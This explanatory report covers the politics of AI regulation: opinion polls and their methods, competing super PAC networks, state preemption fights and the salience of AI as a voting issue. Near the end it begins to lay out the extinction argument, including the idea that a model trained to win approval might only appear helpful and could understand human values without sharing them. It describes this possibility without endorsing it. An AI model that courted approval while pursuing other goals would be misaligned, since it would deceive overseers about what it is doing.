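# Public Opinion and Coalition-Building for AI Regulation in Electoral Politics

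## How public opinion becomes AI law, or fails to

AI regulation means the rules governments set for the companies that build artificial intelligence and for the people and firms that use it. These rules can cover which tests a developer must run before releasing a model, what a chatbot may say to a child, or who pays for a data centre's electricity. In the United States and Britain, large majorities tell pollsters they want AI regulated. Some American states have passed such laws, but by August 2026 Congress had still not agreed on a national framework.

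Gaps like this between opinion and law are common, and political scientists were studying them long before AI became a public issue. Factors that poll figures leave out explain part of the gap.

### Direction, intensity and salience

Suppose a poll finds that 80 per cent of voters want stricter rules for AI. This result shows which side people take (the direction of opinion), but not how strongly they feel (intensity) or how much weight they give the issue compared with others (salience). Intensity and salience often differ. A father may feel very strongly that no chatbot should discuss suicide with his thirteen-year-old and still choose his senator based on food prices.

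Politicians care about salience because it moves votes. Suppose a district has 100 voters, with 80 for stricter rules and 20 against. If 3 of the 80 and 6 of the 20 would switch candidates over the issue, a candidate who supports the rules gains three votes and loses six. That candidate would do better to keep quiet, even if a poll accurately shows 80% support. Few votes seem to have moved on AI so far in either direction. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) judged in July 2026 that candidates were not yet clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

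When an issue has low salience, the majority's preference can fail to become law without anyone openly defeating it. Most people will never hear about technical questions such as how much computing power should trigger a reporting duty. The companies that would have to report do hear about them, and they send people to the committee hearing, the drafting session and later the agency that writes the detailed rules. Legislators meet the companies' side far more often than the other, and they do not expect to lose their seats over the outcome.

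### Whose preferences become policy?

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) is the best-known attempt to measure how often the public gets its way. Gilens and his assistants collected 1,779 questions that national pollsters had asked between 1981 and 2002, each about a specific change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support at different income levels, recorded which powerful interest groups and industries had taken a side, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

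Gilens and Page found that the views of the average citizen (the person with the median income), the views of the affluent (the ninetieth percentile) and the positions of interest groups each predicted what government did when tested separately. The coefficients were 0.64, 0.81 and 0.59, where a higher number means that the chance of adoption rises more steeply with support. They then put all three into one model, which estimates how well each predicts policy when the other two are held constant. The coefficients for the affluent and interest groups changed little, to 0.76 and 0.56, but the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

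Gilens and Page found that, with the views of affluent people and interest groups held neutral, a proposal had roughly a 30 per cent chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens favoured it. With average citizens and interest groups held neutral instead, the chance was 18 per cent if one in five affluent people favoured the proposal and 45 per cent if four in five did. They concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence". Average citizens still often get what they want because affluent people often want the same thing, which Gilens and Page call democracy by coincidence.

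Two of their less famous results matter more for AI. First, interest groups oppose change more often than they support it. Where at least one group took a position, most groups opposed the change in 55 per cent of cases and favoured it in 36 per cent. Second, business groups had nearly twice the combined influence of mass-membership groups because roughly twice as many of them were active on each issue. Individually, the two kinds of group had about equal influence.

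The claim about average citizens has drawn heavy criticism, most of it on the grounds that middle-income and affluent people nearly always agree, which makes it hard to tell from a model whom the government is listening to. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, criticized the step from correlation to cause. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, examined who prevailed when the two groups disagreed. It found that the rich and the middle agree more than 90 per cent of the time, and that when they differ the rich win only a little more often, in a passage quoted by Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016).

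The most thorough critique is Enns (2026), *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, which reanalyzes the same data. To get around the agreement problem, Gilens had kept only the proposals on which income groups differed by more than ten points. Enns shows that this produces Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each of two groups vanishes when the groups are pooled. Among proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did, those with greater support from the poor were more likely to pass. The same was true among proposals that the affluent liked less. But the first set passed more often overall and, by construction, had less support from the poor. Pooling the two sets therefore hides the trend and makes it look as if the views of the poor had no effect.

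The 2014 model does not restrict the data in this way, so the paradox does not apply to it. Enns objects instead that its result depends on a correction for measurement error that is almost certainly too large. When Enns treats the public as a single body, policy responds to it about as much as to interest groups (coefficients of 2.95 and 2.66, on a different scale from those above). Enns does not claim to know that this is the true model, and warns that the data cannot show which income group the government follows.

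The statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns how much this changes. Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?*, accepted the point about method but doubted that it overturned the political lesson, because the data never covered the truly rich. The ninetieth percentile was a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Enns agrees that data on such households don't show how much influence people who can give millions to a campaign have, and those are the people who matter in the politics of AI.

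The strong claim that ordinary voters have no influence now looks doubtful, but both sides of the dispute still accept that organised groups have a good deal of it. A simple count that doesn't depend on a model has also held up. When 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, it happened within four years only about 43 per cent of the time. Gilens and Page attribute this to a system with two chambers, separated powers and many points where a bill can be blocked. This bias towards the status quo hinders campaigners who want a new national AI safety law, because they have to get a bill through Congress, but it helps those defending existing state laws, who only have to stop a bill that would override them.

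### When the public is not watching

Gilens and Page could study only proposals that pollsters had asked about, which leaves out those that drew the least public attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper examined one such subject, the rules on hostile takeovers in Europe and Japan. The stakes are high, since workers lose jobs and old bargains between staff and managers break down, yet the public rarely follows the subject. Political parties and legislatures mostly stayed away from it too, and organised managers got to write the rules.

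On Culpepper's account, managers won through better lobbying and the deference of legislators who assumed that business understood the matter best, more than through campaign donations. This advantage shrinks when voters start to pay attention. *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010) summarizes the argument: "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Culpepper's contrast case, *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay* (2012), covers a fight that involves the same companies but takes place under public scrutiny.

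The theory comes from corporate law, and it may not apply neatly to a technology that is in the news every day. A decade later, Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, acknowledged that the business world had changed but found that quiet lobbying was still thriving. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, add that no issue is inherently quiet or noisy, and that people make it one or the other. If that is right, the two sides can fight over how salient AI is. An issue can also be noisy during an election and go quiet again once a committee starts working on definitions and enforcement budgets.

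### Where the fight takes place in the United States

Every seat in the House of Representatives, and about a third of the Senate, comes up for election every two years. The election midway through a president's term is called the midterm, and the most recent was in November 2026. Before the general election, each party normally picks its candidate in a primary. In many districts, one party's nominee is almost certain to win, so that party's primary decides who holds the seat. Fewer people vote in primaries, so a few million dollars of advertising has more effect there.

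A competitive race, which either side could have won, is a better test of a group's claim of victory than a safe seat, where backing the winner proves very little. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money the cryptocurrency and AI industries' super PACs spent in competitive races had gone to losers.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with a candidate. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) traces the present system to the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*, after which corporations and very rich individuals became a major source of election money. Super PACs must name their donors, but certain nonprofits, known as 501(c)(4) groups, do not have to, and critics call their spending "dark money". When such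 a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the public filing lists the nonprofit but not its donors. Campaign Legal Center, which wants much tighter limits on these practices, counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors ahead of the 2026 midterms.

With Congress slow to act, states have written much of the American law on AI. California requires the developers of the most advanced models to publish safety information and report incidents, and Illinois has built on the California and New York laws. Congress could override such laws, because under the US Constitution a valid federal law takes priority over a conflicting state one. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed this federal override, legally called preemption, since 2025. Preemption can replace state laws with national rules or cancel them without a replacement. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) warned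 that an early proposal would eliminate even uncontroversial protections, such as rules meant to prevent fraud by requiring chatbots to be open with consumers.

The United States has no national referendum, but many states and towns let residents vote directly on a law. A ballot measure avoids the salience problem, because a voter who would never choose a senator based on AI policy still has to answer yes or no when the only question is about a data centre down the road. Local governments also control building permits, so they can impose a data-centre moratorium, a temporary halt to permits for new sites.

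### The two spending networks

Leading the Future is a super PAC network that wants light AI regulation under one set of national rules. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* describes its chief aim as a federal framework that would override stronger state rules. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads the network, told Axios in *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026) that such a framework would create jobs, beat China and protect children. The network launched in August 2025 with $100 million, according to Fortune (2025), and has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. By the end of March 2026, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna had given $12.5 million each, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

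Public First, the rival network, backs candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded it in November 2025. It also has an arm for each party, under a nonprofit parent, Public First Action, which Axios covered in June in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, doubled its contribution in July to a total of $40 million.

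 The company says that none of this money may go towards influencing the election of any candidate.

Advertisements for and against candidates therefore need other donors. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists several Anthropic researchers as donors, along with the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, at least $5.5 million more came from people the network has not named. Critics suspect that Anthropic is promoting rules that would help its own business. The company says it wants mandatory testing of the most powerful models, independent evaluation, and a legal way for government to slow or block a release that poses a serious risk of catastrophe.

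Both networks are trying to change how candidates weigh the political risks of regulating AI. Even if voters will not punish a legislator for ignoring AI, a super PAC can punish one for regulating it, and a rival super PAC can promise to support that legislator. Carson made that promise in June, saying that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". Public First also told Axios for *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) that AI should be a standard campaign topic, and Anthropic said it made its second donation partly to raise the salience of the debate.

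### Who wants rules, and who wants fewer

The AI-risk community consists of researchers, funders, campaigners and online forum members who worry mainly that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. They ask for safety tests and outside checks on the most powerful models, and some want a pause in development. The community is small. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reported that the largest American protest over these concerns, in San Francisco in March 2026, drew about 200 people.

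Trade unions have far more members and a less settled programme. They mostly seek limits on AI in the contracts they negotiate, as Hollywood's writers and actors did in their 2023 strikes. Churches and religious leaders ask lawmakers to protect human dignity and work. Parents' and children's groups want limits on what chatbots may do with minors, and want states to stay free to set those limits. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* publicised a petition to that effect. Opponents of data centres want to stop or delay a particular building, usually over water, electricity bills or the loss of countryside.

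AI investors, many technology executives and free-market groups are on the other side. Americans for Prosperity (2026) and its allies asked Congress to temporarily override state rules while it works out a lasting national approach. They mainly argue that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies down and give China an advantage, which is a real problem if the states diverge. The Fortune commentary *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) replies that the states are not diverging much, and that a few large ones are in effect setting a national standard.

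The groups that want rules find it easier to agree on what to oppose than on what to support. In June 2026 the service workers' union SEIU, consumer organisations and environmentalists were among 130 groups that signed a letter against an override bill, according to Radio Free's *130 groups ask Congress to reject AI preemption bill* (2026). But some on the labour left regard warnings of extinction as industry hype, while some AI-risk campaigners think concern about data centres' water use is greatly exaggerated. Understanding AI also describes a North Carolina primary in which Senator Bernie Sanders, one of the few national politicians to take up the extinction warnings, endorsed one Democrat while a super PAC led by Carson backed the other.

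Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill that could join these causes by banning data centre construction until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law. The ban would give local opponents an immediate halt and everyone else something to bargain with, but one forecaster put the bill's chance of passing at "less than zero".

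## How polls measure support for AI regulation

In polls from 2025 and 2026, American support for stricter AI rules ranged from 45 to 86 per cent. The range comes partly from whom the pollsters reached but more from what they asked, and opinion did not change that much from month to month.

### Whom the pollsters reach

To get a probability sample, pollsters choose people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the answers of 1,397 adults whom interviewers reached by dialling random landline and mobile numbers. A Democratic firm and a Republican firm jointly run Fox News polls, drawing names at random from a national file of registered voters, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026). The University of Pennsylvania surveys the same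 randomly recruited online panel more than once, so the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) can compare the spring and summer answers of the same 1,241 people.

An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to answer questions online, usually for small rewards. Using one is cheaper and much quicker than recruiting a random sample. *National AI Toplines*, from the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, surveyed 2,257 likely voters in two days in November 2025.

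People who join such panels differ from everyone else, so the pollster weights their answers. If people under 30 make up 10 per cent of the sample but 20 per cent of the population, each of them counts double. In the state and district polls behind the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), some respondents counted as much as ten average ones.

Weighting corrects only for traits the pollster has measured. People who take online surveys for extra money may well use chatbots more than others of the same age, sex and schooling, and weighting by those traits won't remove that difference. Random samples have a similar problem because most people don't answer when a pollster calls.

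Pollsters also have to decide whom to survey. Quinnipiac and Annenberg interview adults, whether or not they vote, while Fox interviews registered voters. Campaign groups usually prefer likely voters, whom pollsters identify by asking people about their past voting and future plans. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) checks 2,840 registered voters against commercial voter files, which record who actually voted.

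The survey firm Verasight found that, in its own panel, 59 per cent of people who voted in the 2024 general election wanted the government to regulate AI "significantly", compared with 50 per cent of registered non-voters. Among people who had voted in a primary, the figure was 71 per cent. General-election voters were also less likely than registered non-voters to think that AI's benefits outweigh its harms (47 per cent against 52). Verasight concludes that polls of all adults may understate the pressure on politicians.

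Age could also explain some of the difference between voters and non-voters. Older people vote more, and in the May 2026 Fox poll 84 per cent of voters aged 65 and over called AI regulation urgent, against 69 per cent of those under 30. Verasight's report does not compare voters with non-voters of the same age.

### What the margin of error covers

For a random sample of *n* people, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is

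1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share of people who give a particular answer. Pollsters normally set *p* at 0.5, which produces the largest margin. For the 2,257 people in the Demand Progress poll, this gives 1.96 × √(0.25 / 2,257) = 0.0206, or about 2.1 percentage points.

Demand Progress reports 2.4 points instead. The difference comes from weighting. When some respondents count double or triple, the result depends more heavily on a few people, so chance can distort it more. Solving the formula for sample size with a margin of 2.4 points gives 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.024)², or roughly 1,670 people. The 2,257 weighted interviews are therefore about as informative as 1,670 purely random ones. Statisticians call the ratio between the two numbers, about 1.35, the design effect.

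Annenberg publishes its design effect, 1.67, which means its 1,320 interviews are about as precise as 790 from a simple random sample. This raises the margin of error from 2.7 points to 3.5.

Poll estimates for subgroups are far less certain than those for the full sample. Annenberg's summer survey included only 157 independents, for whom the margin of error is around ten points. For the spring survey, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) put the share of independents who thought the government had done too little on AI at 72 per cent. The centre's later data file puts it at 61 per cent, possibly because it also counts people who named no party as independents. Arguments that depend on what independents think need a larger sample.

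An opt-in panel's margin of error means less than it appears to. Nobody knows how likely any given American was to join the panel, so the calculation assumes that the weighted panel behaves like a random sample. The margin of error in any poll also excludes the effect of question wording, which can be many times larger.

### Rival polls on one California bill

In 2024 the California legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models write safety plans to prevent disasters with mass casualties. Supporters and opponents both commissioned polls, and the results differed widely.

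For its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for regulation to prevent AI catastrophes, polled 1,000 Californians in July. It told respondents that the bill would require companies to "conduct safety tests" and hold them liable for "catastrophic harm" if they had not taken precautions. It then gave both sides' arguments, including the opponents' complaint about "red tape". Support for the bill was 59 per cent, with 20 per cent opposed.

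A month later the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, had Bold Decision survey 1,005 likely voters. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, reported 28 per cent support and 46 per cent opposition. The question described a new state agency that would fine "small startup companies" tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats". It added that some people expected such rules to drive companies and jobs out of California. It gave no argument in favour and did not mention safety. The preceding question stated that AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs.

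The American Prospect, which obtained the poll's full wording, pointed out that SB 1047 applied only to developers spending more than $100 million on training a model, which excludes most small startups. A Chamber spokeswoman replied that the wording came directly from the bill. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called the survey a push poll, meaning one designed to change opinions while appearing to measure them.

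Rosenblatt also writes that voters "express great concern" about the harm such laws could do to innovation and jobs. None of the five questions printed in the memo is about that concern. The question about the bill included the claim about harm, but Rosenblatt treats respondents' opposition to the bill as if they had come up with that reason themselves.

The Chamber's poll reports a smaller margin of error than the other poll, 3.09 points against 5.2, but its margin is the formula's result for 1,005 people with no adjustment for weighting. The 5.2-point margin implies an effective sample of about 355. Both margins are far too small to explain the 31-point gap in support.

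After critics objected to its earlier polls, the AI Policy Institute wrote a new poll on SB1047 in September with Dean Ball, a sceptic of AI regulation who was then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that the question included Ball's main objection, that the bill could concentrate power in a few companies by harming open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify). The question also mentioned the new state board and the attorney general's power to sue. In the poll, 62 per cent of voters supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it.

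The joint poll is the best available evidence of what Californians thought of the bill, because an opponent of the bill helped write the question. It suggests that the Chamber's wording distorted the answer much more than the institute's had. The joint poll still has weaknesses. The institute used web panels, as in its other polls, and put the supporters' argument at the end of a long question, where respondents were most likely to remember it. When respondents heard that supporters included Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and that critics included Nancy Pelosi, support fell to 48 per cent, with 33 per cent siding with the critics. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill later that month.

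### Opinions about unfamiliar proposals

Hardly anyone who answered these polls had read SB 1047. When people have no settled view of a proposal, they form one from the information in the question, so changing the description changes the opinion. The institute's July survey shows this within a single sample. The bill's most popular element drew 74 per cent support, the figure campaigners tend to quote, and 5 per cent opposition. But when the pollster asked whether state legislators should vote for the bill, 47 per cent said yes, 15 per cent said no, and 38 per cent were not sure, a share that legislators have reason to consider.

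Agreement bias can also distort polls. Some people will agree with almost any statement, out of politeness or because agreeing takes less thought. Verasight asked whether respondents agreed that AI would increase unemployment, and 78 per cent did. When Quinnipiac University let people choose between fewer jobs, more jobs and not much difference, 70 per cent chose fewer. Similarly, 51 per cent of Verasight's respondents agreed that AI would improve their daily lives, while only 34 per cent of Quinnipiac's expected it to do them more good than harm. Verasight's figures were higher for both the negative and the positive statement, as agreement bias would predict. But agreement bias can't fully explain the differences, because Verasight's respondents were also fairly positive on a balanced question about benefits and harms (48 per cent to 52), and Verasight offered no middle answer.

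The usual remedy is to offer two opposing statements and ask which comes closer to the respondent's view. In an unusually informative pair of such questions, Demand Progress asked whether people worried more that the government would regulate AI too little or too much, and then asked the same about business in general.

| More worried that government will regulate… | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
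|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI too little | 68% | 71% | 71% | 62% |
| AI too much | 21% | 20% | 20% | 24% |
| business too little | 44% | 65% | 47% | 25% |
| business too much | 45% | 27% | 43% | 61% |

Democrats answered the questions about business and AI in nearly the same way. Among Republicans, 25 per cent worried about too little regulation of business, but 62 per cent worried about too little regulation of AI. The demand for AI rules is therefore more than a general taste for regulation. One flaw in the design is that the file lists "not enough" first for AI and "too much" first for business. If respondents saw the options in that order, people who tend to pick the first answer would have widened the gap between the Republican results, though it's hard to believe they account for all 37 points.

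Republican support for state AI laws looks less secure when a poll question names the parties. When Demand Progress asked whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws, without naming a party, Republicans said yes by 47 per cent to 41. Later in the poll, it described a Republican plan to block state laws through the annual defence bill, said that Democrats opposed it, and gave each party's argument. Republicans backed their party's plan by 44 per cent to 32. The two questions differ in more than the party labels, so the comparison can't isolate the labels' effect, but it gives advocates a reason to worry that a broad majority might not last if AI became a normal party issue.

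Small changes in wording affect poll results even without party labels. Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests how political messages affect support for Democrats, surveyed Americans through web panels in January 2026. Its presentation of the results that spring, *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, reports that 57 per cent say AI is moving too fast and 2 per cent too slowly. Yet 44 per cent are optimistic about the "future development" of AI and 41 per cent pessimistic. These answers are compatible, because someone can expect good things from AI and still want them to arrive more slowly. But when the question was about AI's long-term impact on "society as a whole", only 18 per cent were optimistic and 39 per cent pessimistic. An industry group and a campaign for a pause could each quote this presentation accurately and give opposite impressions.

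### Trade-offs and briefings

People give up nothing by saying they want AI to be safe, and nearly everyone says so. A trade-off question states what they would have to give up. Gallup asked one in 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80 per cent of respondents wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Support for maintaining the rules was 88 per cent among Democrats and 79 per cent among both Republicans and independents. The think tank's main interest is keeping America ahead in technology, so it had no obvious motive to tilt the question towards caution.

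Other pollsters mentioned the risk of falling behind China and still found majorities for caution. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports that 80 per cent of registered voters told Fox News in December 2025 that they preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (2026), by the polling firm Change Research, reports that a majority supported stricter rules even if America might lose its lead, though Republicans were less keen than others.

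These results make it harder to argue that support for regulation would disappear if people faced a trade-off. But "more slowly" is a vague trade-off. None of the questions asked people to accept a delayed medical treatment, a more expensive service or a smaller pension fund, and Gallup did not ask which rules they had in mind. Pollsters can also word one option to make it unappealing. Blue Rose Research asked people to choose between help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for innovation that would let tech companies "profit while eliminating jobs in the US", and 20 per cent chose the incentives.

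The AI Policy Institute's recent polls have a related weakness, because they compare regulation with no regulation, a position hardly anyone in American politics argues for. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll that asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Mandatory safety and security standards, meant to stop AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, beat a no-regulation option that left all responsibility with users by 78 per cent to 14. Leading the Future, the industry-funded super PAC network, asks for one light national rulebook, so a poll on the actual dispute would have to compare strict standards with that. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) has the same problem. It reports that voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred guardrails to no regulation by 81 per cent to 6.

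In its in-depth surveys, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation has respondents read a briefing on an unfamiliar proposal and judge arguments for and against it before they answer. For a proposed treaty to ban weapons that choose and attack targets without human control, the arguments included the claim that a ban could give an advantage to enemies who went ahead anyway. The university reported that 74 per cent of respondents supported the treaty, down from 81 per cent in 2024. Support was 75 per cent among Republicans and 77 per cent among Democrats.

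This method comes closer than an ordinary poll to measuring what people would think if they had time to consider the issue. It is less useful for predicting opinion during a campaign, when voters hear more slogans from one side than the other and don't have to read opposing arguments. For its 2026 series in competitive states and districts, which included AI, the Program for Public Consultation chose policies that had support from both parties in earlier national surveys. The agreement it found shows that this support holds up locally, but not how often Democrats and Republicans agree on policies in general.

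### From the result to the headline

Campaign groups select the poll results that suit them. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants strict rules, published *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a useful digest of results from dozens of polls, with their sponsors and dates. The digest opens with Gallup's finding that 97 per cent of Americans think AI safety should be subject to rules. In the same survey, 54 per cent wanted the government to write rules for the companies, and 53 per cent wanted the companies to agree on rules among themselves. Respondents could evidently choose both, but a large part of the 97 per cent did not ask for government rules.

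The digest also cites the December Fox poll, in which 80 per cent favoured caution and only one voter in ten wanted the president to regulate AI. It leaves out the most popular answer to the second question, the tech industry itself, at 28 per cent. State governments got 26 per cent and Congress 24. In April, Verasight similarly found that 43 per cent held the developers primarily responsible for AI safety, 28 per cent the government and 26 per cent an independent body. Some of these people may mean that companies should pay for the damage they cause, which is compatible with strict laws, but the polls don't show whether they do.

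Opponents of state laws can be just as selective. Annenberg found in the spring that 52 per cent of Americans wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI regulation, only 15 per cent wanted the states to, and a third were unsure. But people who want the federal government to lead may not want it to override state laws. Demand Progress found that 53 per cent wanted a minimum federal standard to which states could add, while 34 per cent wanted a single national standard that states could not exceed.

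### Opinion in 2026

The probability samples all show that a clear majority wants more regulation, including a majority of Republicans. In March, 74 per cent of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in June and July, 68 per cent said the government had done too little, and 8 per cent said it had done too much. In May, 80 per cent of registered voters in a Fox poll put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

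A poll from early June gave a much lower figure. Noble Predictive Insights surveyed 2,585 people for the news site The Center Square, and 45 per cent of registered voters said there was "too little" government regulation of AI (Columbia Gorge News, 2026). Another 23 per cent thought the amount about right and 13 per cent too much. About a fifth chose none of these answers, compared with 1 per cent in the Annenberg survey. Without them, "too little" rises to about 56 per cent in the Noble poll and 69 per cent in Annenberg's. The ease of saying "don't know" therefore explains part of the gap, and the rest must come from the samples or the wording. Read cautiously, the polls suggest that between half and three quarters of Americans want more regulation, and that some of them hold this view loosely.

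| Poll | Who paid | Sample and date | Answer | All | Dem. | Ind. | Rep. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | The university | 1,397 adults, March 2026 | Government not doing enough on AI | 74% | 88% | 80% | 59% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | The centre | 1,320 adults, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little | 68% | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| Balara | Fox News | 1,002 registered voters, May 2026 | Protect the public before innovation | 80% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
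| Verasight | Verasight | 2,840 registered voters, April 2026 | Regulate AI significantly | 57% | 65% | 53% | 54% |
| Vigers and Lall | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | US adults, 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI is slower | 80% | 88% | 79% | 79% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans ranges from 6 to 29 points, depending on whether the question mentions the government's record. Democrats are more critical than Republicans when asked to judge what "the government" has done under a Republican president, but the two parties nearly agree when asked about priorities.

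*Americans and AI 2026* (2026), by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, shows this effect over time. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. Between the two surveys, the White House passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The figure fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats. Many Democrats thus want more AI regulation from a government they don't trust to do it well.

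AI remains less partisan than most subjects. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans said she would have. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. Voters did not clearly prefer either party on AI in an April Fox poll. They chose the Democrats by 51 per cent to 46, a lead within the margin of error (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

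Asking the same question repeatedly is the only safe way to measure a trend, and polls that do so show unease growing faster than demand for regulation. Quinnipiac's 74 per cent was up from 69 in April 2025, a rise only slightly larger than chance could produce between two polls of this size. Annenberg's rise from 65 to 68 per cent between spring and summer was not statistically significant, even among people who answered both times. Over the year to March 2026, though, the share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent, and the share who expected it to reduce jobs from 56 to 70 per cent. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Opposition to new data centres nearby grew even faster in Annenberg's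 two surveys.

In February, Pew found that 63 per cent of respondents thought AI was moving "too quickly". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64 per cent said "too fast" in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The majority looks stable, although the two polls did not ask identical questions.

### How much AI weighs with voters

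In the May Fox poll, 40 per cent of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37 per cent said it was very urgent. The question was closed, meaning that the interviewer named the subject and offered a list of answers. Respondents did not have to rank AI against other issues and could call as many issues urgent as they liked.

Gallup regularly asks an open question instead. Interviewers ask people to name the most important problem facing the country, without suggesting answers, and sort the replies into categories afterwards. In July 2026, 28 per cent of adults named the government or poor leadership, 12 per cent immigration, 11 per cent the economy in general and 11 per cent the cost of living, according to Gallup (2026). Less than half of one per cent gave an answer in the category for the advance of computers and technology,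 which had reached 1 per cent in April and had not exceeded that in any month of the year.

The open-ended question probably understates concern about AI. Someone who fears that AI will take her job may answer "jobs", and someone whose electricity bill went up after a data centre opened may answer "the cost of living". Gallup would count both answers as economic concerns. But only 1 per cent of respondents named unemployment or jobs in July, so that category can't include many people whose underlying concern is AI.

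A ranked list falls in between, because it mentions AI but has people rank it against other issues. Blue Rose Research placed AI 29th of 39 issues and found that its importance had grown more than any other issue's over the previous year. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities shortly before the November election. An AP-NORC survey likewise put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

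Campaigners often respond to AI's low salience by asking people directly about their votes. In January 2024 the AI Policy Institute found that 76 per cent of voters preferred a candidate who supported regulating AI, a figure that Public Citizen still cites. But that question leaves out every other difference between the candidates. The institute's July 2024 survey on SB 1047 let respondents say that a state representative's support for the bill wouldn't make a difference to their vote, and 47 per cent did. Another 38 per cent said they would be more likely to vote for a representative who had supported it, and 16 per cent said they would be more likely to vote against.

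In November 2025, Demand Progress asked how voters would react if their member of Congress supported blocking state AI laws. Forty-six per cent said they would be less likely to vote for that member, and 30 per cent said they would be more likely. Respondents could also say they were not sure, but "no difference" was not an option.

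## Extinction warnings and everyday harms in message experiments

Few people choose candidates based on AI policy, so campaigners for stricter rules want a message that would make the issue matter more to voters. The AI-risk community's best-known message is the extinction argument, that governments should restrict AI because it might wipe out or permanently disempower humanity. Researchers and campaign groups have tested this argument on the public, usually against warnings about everyday harms such as lost jobs.

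### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the premise that AI may soon exceed human ability in most areas that matter, including science, planning and persuasion. Progress has sometimes been faster than predicted. Kestin and Soares (2026) note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that AI reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad over a decade earlier than forecasters had expected.

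The next premise is that nobody can yet reliably set such a system's goals. Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour they approve of, but a model that has learned to help people and one that has learned to win approval may behave identically in training. A common reply is that today's models learn from human writing, so they may be good at understanding what people value. Supporters of the argument answer that a system can understand those values without sharing them.

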